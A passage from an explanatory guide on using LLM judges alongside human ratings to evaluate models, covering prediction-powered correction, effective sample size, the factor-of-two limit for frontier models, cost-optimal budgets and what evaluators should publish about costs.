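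Adding the measured gap cancels any judge's bias because, averaged over all possible samples, it equals the true gap between the human and judge averages. A judge that passes everything would have an average of 100%, and the correction would bring the score back to the lawyer's average on the sample. A poor judge therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, the name Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues gave it in *Science* in 2023. The idea is much older. In double sampling, a survey takes a cheap measurement from a large sample and an expensive one from a random part of it. A forester might estimate the volume of every tree by eye, then fell and measure a few to correct the estimates. Kim treats the uncollected human ratings as missing data. In most studies, researchers have to guess why data are missing,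 but here they know, because they chose at random which outputs people would rate.

### What can bias the result

The guarantee fails if the evaluator doesn't choose the outputs for human rating at random. Suppose half the outputs are long, and the judge's pass rate is 5 points too high on short outputs and 25 points too high on long ones, so its overall pass rate is 15 points too high. If the raters score only short outputs to save time, the correction removes 5 points and leaves the other 10.

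The raters' errors also remain in the result, because the method corrects the judge's scores towards the raters' judgments. If crowd workers pass 10 percentage points more outputs than experts would, the corrected score will be about 10 points too high, however many outputs the judge scores.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using the same human ratings to tune the judge's prompt and to correct its scores. An evaluator who revises the prompt after reading the judge's disagreements with people will make it fit those outputs better than the rest, so the correction will be too small. Tuning the judge on separate outputs avoids this bias.

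Automatic scores need correcting even when they agree closely with human ratings. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using judges with various biases. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores found the most false differences when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because these judges have little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. Higher agreement did reduce the risk for pass/fail scores, but at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37%, when it should have been 5%.

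### How much precision the judge adds

A weak judge can make the simple correction less precise than the human ratings alone, because its random errors add to the scatter. The evaluator can prevent this by giving the judge's scores a weight, *w*:

corrected score = human average on *n* + *w* × (judge's average on *N* − judge's average on *n*).

Setting *w* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *w* = 0 gives the human average. In the tenancy example, a weight of 0.5 gives 47.5%. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the result unbiased.

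The best weight depends on the correlation between the human and judge scores. This section calls it ρ, the symbol used earlier for the similarity of items from one source. If σ² is the variance of the human scores, the judge's scores can predict a part of them with variance ρ²σ², and the remainder has variance (1 − ρ²)σ². The best weight is ρ times the standard deviation of the human scores, divided by that of the judge's scores. With this weight, the evaluator averages the predictable part over all *N* outputs and the remainder over only the *n* that people rated. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

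variance = σ² × [ρ²/*N* + (1 − ρ²)/*n*].

The mean of *n* human ratings alone has a variance of σ²/*n*. With the best weight, adding the judge's scores either reduces this variance or leaves it unchanged. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the human ratings, and the estimate is unreliable if there are few of them.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give an example of why the weight placed on automatic labels matters. They used three models from 2025 and 2026 to label online comments as hate speech or not, then estimated how the results differed between platforms. Human ratings alone gave a typical error of 5.23 percentage points. Using those ratings to correct the models' labels, with the labels at full weight, increased the error to between 5.67 and 6.25 points. A version that used the human ratings to set the weight reduced the error to between 4.81 and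 4.86 points.

The variance formula also shows how many human ratings the evaluator needs. To match the precision of *n*\* human ratings,

*n* = *n*\* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × *n*\*/*N*).

In Kim's example, the evaluator wants the precision of 200 human ratings and the judge has a ρ² of 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings are enough. Scoring more outputs can lower that number, but not below 200 × 0.3 = 60. The table applies the formula to other judges.

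| ρ² | Judge scores 400 outputs | Judge scores 2,000 | No limit on judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

An evaluator who already has *n* human ratings can turn the formula round to find their effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*)).

With 100 human ratings, 1,000 judged outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 156. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In the worst simulated case at that level, the judge added only 6% to the effective sample size. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system, so the 22 ratings in the last row of the table would be too few, even though the formula allows them.

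A small sample can also contain no disagreements. The method would then treat the judge as perfect, although 30 matching ratings are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented ratings to the sample, one where the judge's score is slightly too high and one where it is slightly too low.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to the saving

For pass/fail scores, ρ² depends on the model's true pass rate *p*, the share *t* of correct outputs that the judge passes, the share *f* of incorrect outputs that it passes, and the share *m* of all outputs that it passes:

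ρ² = (*t* − *f*)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

The judge in the first section fails 10% of correct outputs and passes 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true pass rate is 50%, the judge scores 80% of outputs correctly, but ρ² is only 0.375. If the true pass rate is 90%, the judge scores 88% correctly and ρ² falls to 0.24. A judge that passed 90% of that model's outputs at random would score 82% correctly and have no bias, but its ρ² would be zero and it would not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

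Inconsistent human ratings also limit the saving. If two raters' scores for the same outputs have a correlation of *r* and their errors are independent, even a judge that measured quality perfectly would have a ρ² of only *r* with one person's ratings. In EuroExec, the test of business advice described earlier, the correlation between two experts' rubric scores was 0.29, so a judge could have saved at most about 29% of the single ratings. Averaging several experts' scores for each output would raise this limit.

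An evaluator needs an estimate of ρ² to plan the study, and that estimate also requires human ratings. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to use fewer of them. The method draws 20 random subsets of outputs, measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each, and has people rate the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. It reduced the error in estimates of judge–human correlation by 18.7% on average and needed 32.5% fewer human ratings than random selection. It is best kept for planning, because the chosen subset is no longer a simple random sample and the result is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

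### Correcting the gap between two models

To compare two models, the evaluator can apply the correction to the difference between their scores on each item. People rate both models' outputs for a random set of items, and the judge scores both outputs for every item. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when the judge scores plenty of items, the share of human ratings saved is the squared correlation between the human score differences and the judge's score differences. If the squared correlation is 0.4, the evaluator needs about 40% fewer human ratings.

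The correlation between human and automatic scores can be much lower for the difference between two models than for either model alone. An automatic judge and a lawyer may both give low marks to answers about an unusually hard tenancy problem, which raises the correlation between their scores. But if the problem is equally hard for both models, this agreement doesn't help show which model is better. An evaluator who plans a comparison using the correlation for single scores could therefore collect too few human ratings.

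Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of translations, each with 11 to 17 translation systems. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to estimate the true difference between each pair of systems. With one automatic scorer and no correction, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. Having people rate the same items for both systems was almost always better. Using different items for each system increased the average variance of the corrected difference by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

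In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test found too many false differences when there were few human ratings. For small samples, they recommend a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the measured one. This test produced fewer false positives but was somewhat less likely to detect real differences.

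### The cheapest mix of human and automatic ratings

The evaluator can reduce the variance by judging more outputs or by collecting more human ratings. One more judged output reduces the variance by about σ²ρ²/*N*², and one more human rating reduces it by about σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*². In the cheapest design, a dollar spent on either has the same effect, so each reduction divided by its price must be equal. This gives

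*N*/*n* = √(ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × price of a human rating / price of an extra judged output).

The price of an extra judged output includes the cost of generating it, unless it already exists. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent rule from the judge's average squared error.

At the prices used earlier, an expert rating costs $4.17 and an extra judged output costs 9.1 cents, including 8 cents to generate it. With a ρ² of 0.7, the cheapest design uses about ten judged outputs for each human rating. For about $376, 74 human ratings and 740 judged outputs give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. Having the expert rate 200 outputs would cost $850, and Kim's mix of 65 human ratings and 2,000 judged outputs would cost $453. If the outputs already existed, the best ratio would be about 30 judged outputs for each human rating.

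A judge whose ratings correlate better with people's is usually worth a higher price. If the judge in this example were free, the total would fall by only $9. A judge that raised ρ² to 0.8 would reduce the total to about $320, even if it cost 7.4 cents per rating instead of 1.1. The correlation limits the saving because the evaluator would still need a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original human ratings even if extra judged outputs cost nothing.

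The formula can also give a ratio below one, which means that people should rate every output. With a ρ² of 0.7 and the same expert, this happens when an extra judged output costs more than $9.73, as many agent runs do. An evaluator who has paid for such a run gets more from having an expert rate it than from paying for more runs that only a judge will score.

### The factor-of-two limit

Evaluators most want to save expert time on the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) proves that when a model is better than the judge, the judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed.

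The theorem applies to pass/fail scores and treats the human ratings, collected on a random sample, as the truth. It assumes that the judge is right about at least half the outputs, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. This is a natural assumption for tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform. The method for combining human ratings with judge scores must also be unbiased and can't use the content of the prompts. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the effective sample size is at most twice the number of human ratings, even with unlimited judge scores.

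Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge makes ten mistakes. The judge is most useful if all ten mistakes are correct answers that it fails. The 80 outputs it passes are then all correct, so they have no variance. Half of the 20 it fails are correct, so the variance among them is 0.25. They make up a fifth of the outputs, which leaves an unexplained variance of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the judge explains only 44% of it. Each human rating is then worth at most 1.8 ratings made without the judge.

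The general argument follows the same steps:

1. Let *r* be the share of correct outputs among those with a given judge score. The variance that the judge leaves unexplained is the average of *r*(1 − *r*).
2. If someone used *r* as the probability of guessing "correct" for each output, their error rate would be the average of 2*r*(1 − *r*), exactly twice the unexplained variance.
3. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, this error rate is at least 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's true pass rate. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − *p*)/2.
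4. The total variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the unexplained variance by the total gives at least 1/(2*p*), which is never less than half.

The effective sample size is therefore at most 2*p* times the number of human ratings. For a model that passes 70% of items, the limit is 1.4 times that number. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method has a lower variance under these conditions, so a different correction formula would not raise this limit.

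Measured savings were usually below the limit. An equivalent correction from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic scores of that time. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. The effective sample size more than doubled only when these judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly doubled it for some models but never fully doubled it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it stayed below double even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Both the judges and the models they score have improved since then.

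### When a judge can save more than half

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can exceed the limit of two. The maximum rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes, and to ten if it makes a fifth as many. These are upper limits, and the judge's actual ρ² may be much lower. Small, cheap models intended for a product are good candidates, because a much stronger model can judge them. So are tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as confirming that a cited web page supports a claim.

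Graded scores contain information that pass-or-fail verdicts leave out. A judge that gives one answer a 55% chance of being correct and another a 99% chance would pass both, but a human rating is far more likely to contradict the first. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B instead of its verdicts, the savings in human ratings increased for every model tested. The effective sample size slightly more than doubled for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but it stayed below double for the stronger Claude 3.5. They proved that the factor-of-two limit on verdicts also applies to graded scores if the judge's probabilities, once adjusted to match the true rates, are no more accurate than the model's answers.

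The gain from graded scores persists with newer models. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category on three sets of texts, including news sentences and reports of protests. After a full-weight correction with human ratings, using the probabilities instead of the most likely category reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. Matching those reductions without the probabilities would have taken 7% to 59% more human ratings. When no human ratings were used, the probabilities gave the lower error in only five of nine comparisons. Asking the judge for a probability costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing whenever the evaluator plans to correct the scores.

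The theorem does not cover human ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. For these ratings, a judge's ρ² may be above 0.5 even when the evaluated model is strong. Evaluators have to measure ρ² for their own task.

### Choosing which outputs people rate

An evaluator can select outputs for human rating at random but give some a higher chance of selection than others. If the judge is unreliable on some kinds of output, the evaluator can have people rate more of those, then weight the results to represent the full set.

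Kim divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and sets the fraction that humans rate separately for each. If human scores vary equally in every group, the best fraction for a group is proportional to its √(1 − ρ²). In one example, the judge scores two groups of 500 outputs, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Rating the same fraction of both groups would take about 102. A poor allocation can take many more, such as 150 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second, or 195 in total, to reach the same target.

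The savings are small unless the groups differ greatly. Kim found a maximum saving of 12.9% over equal rates, for groups with a ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was just over 2%. An evaluator without earlier data on each group might spend more measuring the correlations than the allocation would save.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give each output its own probability of being rated by a person. The best probability is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, capped at 100%. If the judge gives an output a probability *g* of being correct, and these probabilities are accurate, the expected squared error is *g*(1 − *g*). People would then rate an output with *g* = 0.5 about 3.6 times as often as one with *g* = 0.98. To keep the result unbiased, the evaluator divides the difference between the human rating and the judge's score by the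 output's probability of selection, so a difference on an output with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times.

With this weighting, overconfident judges can make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next, though it remains unbiased. If a judge gives an output the wrong score with near certainty, that output may have only a 1% chance of getting a human rating. Usually nobody rates it and the error stays in the estimate, but if someone does, the difference between the human and automatic scores is multiplied by 100. Setting a minimum probability of human rating for every output limits this variation.

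Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena prompts by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. When they kept only the prompts on which the judge was most or least certain, it needed about 50%. These savings may not carry over to human rating, because the expensive rater was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair. The cheap judge was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's votes.

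In that test they had learned the judge's error pattern from earlier comparisons of other models. When they had to learn it from 200 fully rated outputs instead, accuracy improved less. On a test of question answering with real human ratings, the method beat human rating alone. But using the judge's uncertainty to choose which outputs humans rated was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too inaccurate. Most evaluators can therefore start with random selection at the cheapest ratio, which gives most of the saving without a model of the judge's errors.

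The usual formulas also don't apply when earlier human ratings determine which outputs people see next, for example when a ranking site shows voters the pairs of models that are hardest to tell apart. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings built this way.

### Correcting with the judge's known error rates

The first section gave another way to correct a judge's pass rate. If the judge passes a share *t* of correct outputs and a share *f* of incorrect ones, then

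true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a judge passes 90% of good outputs (*t*) and 30% of bad ones (*f*), and it passes 66% of a model's outputs, the implied true pass rate is 60%. If the evaluator knows both error rates, this method has no minimum number of human ratings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in that case, each output with only a judge score is worth ρ² of a human rating. In Kim's example, with 65 human ratings and 1,935 other judged outputs, the effective sample size would be about 1,420 instead of 200.

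However, the rates are rarely known so well. If *f* were really 35% in the example, the true pass rate would be 56%, and having the judge score more outputs would not correct the estimate of 60%. Rates measured on last year's model may also be wrong for this year's. By Shen and colleagues' formulas, if a model passes 95% of items, a small error in *t* shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in *f*, because nearly all the outputs are correct.

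The evaluator can instead estimate both error rates from human ratings of the current model's outputs. In large samples, this has the same variance as the weighted correction, so the advantage disappears. Shen and colleagues propose estimating the pass rate and both error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a plausible range calculated from the human ratings. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to collecting about 10% more human ratings. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

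The gains were largest when human ratings were scarce. The models in these tests were small or old by 2026 standards. The compromise may be worth the extra work for a test with a few dozen human ratings. With several hundred, the weighted correction is simpler, nearly as precise, and does not depend on assumptions about the judge's error rates.

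## A worked budget: comparing two models under four designs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models would pass more items on a benchmark of 10,000 items with pass/fail ratings. An expert rating costs $4.89 and a rating by a GPT-5.4 judge costs $0.0085, the prices in the translation study by Popov and colleagues. The judge's ρ², the squared correlation between its ratings and the experts', is 0.5. A judge that is right about 85% of the time on both good and bad outputs has this ρ² if the model passes half the items. The budget initially leaves out the cost of generating outputs, which is assumed to be negligible.

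These values are only illustrative. The translation experts averaged 21 minutes per translation, but they marked individual errors, which takes longer than giving a pass/fail verdict. A ρ² of 0.5 is optimistic for a frontier model because of the factor-of-two limit described in the previous section.

### When outputs cost almost nothing

The table gives the total cost for both models, excluding setup. The standard errors are for each model's pass rate, assuming it is close to 50%.

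| Design | Cost | Expert hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Experts rate everything | $97,800 | 7,084 | 0.5 points |
| B. The judge rates everything | $170 | 0 | 0.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
| C. Experts rate 500 random items | $4,890 | 354 | 2.2 points |
| D. Experts rate 500 random items and the judge rates everything | $5,060 | 354 | 1.6 points |

Rating everything would take 20 experts ten weeks at 35 hours a week. Five experts could rate the 500 items in two weeks.

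The judge alone is by far the cheapest choice, and its total error would be smaller than design D's if its bias were less than about 1.5 points. But the example judge in the first section has a bias of ten points for a model that passes half the items. An evaluator with no human ratings cannot tell whether the judge's bias is small enough.

Design D uses the experts' ratings to correct the judge's average, with the weighted correction from the previous section. It costs $170 more than the expert sample alone and cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.6. To reach 1.6 points without the judge, experts would have to rate about 952 items for each model, which would cost $9,310 and take 674 hours. Design D therefore costs 46% less and takes 47% less of the experts' time.

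Greater precision still requires more expert ratings. Reducing the standard error to one point under design D takes about 1,430 expert ratings per model and costs about $14,100. With experts alone, it would take 2,500 ratings per model and cost $24,450.

The evaluator wants to compare the models, so the precision of the gap between them matters more than the precision of each score. If the models differ on 20% of items, and the experts rate the same 500 items for both, design C can reliably detect a gap of 5.6 points. Design D can detect a gap of 4.1 points if ρ² is also 0.5 for the differences between the models' scores, or 4.7 points if it is only 0.3. Having experts rate every item would lower the detectable gap to about 1.3 points. Designs C and D are therefore unsuitable if the evaluator expects the models to be two points apart.

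### A simpler way to use the judge's ratings

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of design D that needs no correction formula. The evaluator sorts the outputs into groups by the judge's score and has people rate the same fraction of each group. The estimate is the mean of the groups' average human ratings, weighted by each group's share of all outputs.

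If the judge passes 60% of a model's outputs, for example, the experts would rate 300 outputs that it passed and 200 that it failed. If the experts pass 85% of the first group and 15% of the second, the estimated pass rate is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 15% = 57%. With a pass/fail judge, this estimate has the same standard error as the weighted correction.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on three collections of human preferences and on 19 systems that answer questions with citations. They hid the human ratings and revealed only those each method selected. After they sorted outputs into ten groups by score, the best correction of the kind they tested reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Rating a larger fraction of some groups sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about outputs on which human ratings varied.

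They also found that more precise scores for individual systems did not always make it easier to pick the best one. To compare two models directly, the evaluator could sort the items into four groups by verdict: both models pass, only A passes, only B passes, or both fail. The experts would then rate both models' outputs for every item drawn.

### When each output costs $1.84

The average agent run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84. At that price, 20,000 outputs would cost $36,800. The next table adds the cost of outputs to the four designs and includes two cheaper ways of matching design D's precision.

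| Design | Outputs per model | Expert ratings per model | Cost of outputs | Cost of ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Experts rate everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | $36,800 | $97,800 | $134,600 |
| B. The judge rates everything | 10,000 | 0 | $36,800 | $170 | $36,970 |
| C. Experts rate 500 random items | 500 | 500 | $1,840 | $4,890 | $6,730 |
| D. Expert sample plus the judge on everything | 10,000 | 500 | $36,800 | $5,060 | $41,860 |
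| Experts alone, as precise as D | 952 | 952 | $3,500 | $9,310 | $12,810 |
| Cheapest mix, as precise as D | 1,250 | 770 | $4,600 | $7,550 | $12,150 |

Design D was about half the price of equally precise expert ratings when outputs were free, but now it costs more than three times as much. The judge's ratings are still cheap, but the judge can add precision only by scoring outputs that no expert has rated, and the evaluator has to pay $1.84 for each of those.

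The formula in the previous section gives the cheapest mix, in which the evaluator generates about 1,250 outputs per model and experts rate about 770 of them. This costs only 5% less than using experts alone, but it saves 19% of the experts' time, or about 130 hours, so it may still be worthwhile for an evaluator with enough money but too few experts.

A cheap judge therefore saves little when the outputs are the expensive part of an evaluation. If other prices stay the same, using design D on all 10,000 items costs as much as using experts alone when the price per output is about 24 cents. Above that price, the evaluator should generate fewer outputs. Even the cheapest mix stops saving money at about $4.30 per output.

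An agent run can cost more or less than the 24-cent limit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports that running 555 tasks cost from $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna to $191 with Claude Opus 5, or from less than a cent to 34 cents per task. Having the judge score all 10,000 outputs is still a good plan at the lower price, but not at the higher one.

However, those prices leave out the judge and the simulated user, a second model that plays the customer in conversations with the agent. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, these two together cost an average of $0.59 per agent run. If they cost as much here, even the runs with GPT-5.6 Luna would be too expensive for design D.

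A more expensive judge also changes the result. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, scoring one report takes about 35 model calls and costs about $0.36. At that price, judging all 20,000 outputs would cost $7,200, more than the 1,000 expert ratings in design D cost. If each agent run costs $1.84, the cheapest mix of judge and expert ratings would cost about $13,000, slightly more than using experts alone. The judge would then save money only if it cost less than about $0.28 per rating.

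If another evaluator has already published both models' outputs for all 10,000 items, design D again costs $5,060.

### Changing the wage and the judge

An expert rating costs $4.89 at the translation study's wage of about $13.80 an hour and would cost $17.71 at $50 an hour. The table shows the separate effects of raising the wage to $50 and lowering ρ² to 0.2, the minimum Arawjo accepts. In each row, experts alone rate enough items to match design D's precision.

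| Assumption | Design D, free outputs | Experts alone, free outputs | Saving with free outputs | Saving with outputs at $1.84, cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $5,060 | $9,310 | 46% | 5% |
| Experts at $50 an hour | $17,880 | $33,730 | 47% | 21% |
| ρ² of 0.2 | $5,060 | $6,040 | 16% | None |

The wage hardly changes the percentage saved when outputs are free, because expert ratings make up nearly all of the cost with or without the judge. The wage matters more for agents. When an expert rating costs almost ten times as much as an output, the cheapest mix includes more outputs for the judge to score: about 1,950 per model, of which experts rate about 630.

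With a lower ρ², design D costs the same but its result is less precise. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 2.0, and the 500 expert ratings give the precision of about 617 instead of 952. At this lower ρ², the best plan for agents that cost $1.84 per run is to leave out the judge and have experts rate every output.

If the pilot estimate of ρ² is 0.5 but the true value is 0.2, the evaluator would need about 277 more expert ratings per model to reach the planned precision. These would cost about $2,700 if the outputs are free. An evaluator who cannot recruit experts a second time should plan with a ρ² somewhat below the pilot estimate.

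### What to publish so that others can check the cost

Kapoor and colleagues observe that evaluations of agents rarely report what they cost. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance, states that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge. A short record of quantities and prices would let readers check a budget like the one above or recalculate it for their own circumstances.

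Token counts are more useful than a total in dollars because prices change. Kapoor and colleagues date their token prices (24 September 2025) and made them easy to update. *CRM-Agent-Bench* says its price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is introductory and ends on 31 December 2026, so the same number of tokens may cost a different amount in January. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends also reporting the amount billed, and counting cached and uncached input separately.

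The record should include failed runs, because they can use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares agents on one software task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. If 30 of 100 runs failed and these medians were typical, a record of only the completed runs would omit almost half of the input tokens. The study reports the cost of completed runs separately from the cost of failure, which is useful for finding the price of finished work, but an evaluator planning a budget needs the total for all runs.

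For human ratings, hours matter as much as dollars, because they let a reader work out the cost at another wage.

For the judge, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions about the whole evaluation, from its purpose to its possible harms. The questions most relevant to cost are about the model's version and settings, the date of access, the prompts, and the API and computing costs. Arawjo's checklist adds how the evaluator chose outputs for human rating, ρ² for each condition, and the effective sample size.

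Together, these recommendations and the needs of the worked budget suggest a record with seven entries.

| Entry | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Tokens | New input, cached input and output for each model, with the judge and any simulated user listed separately |
| Prices | The price of each kind of token, its date, any discount or promotion, and the total billed |
| Failed runs | How many failed or needed a retry, why, what they cost, and whether the score includes them |
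| Rater hours and pay | Total hours, including training, the number of ratings, and the hourly pay |
| Judge version | The exact model, date of use, settings and full prompt |
| Validation sample | How many outputs people rated for each model, how the evaluator drew them, and the resulting ρ² |
| Choice of items | The size of the full test set, the number of items used, and whether the evaluator drew them at random or selected them by another method |
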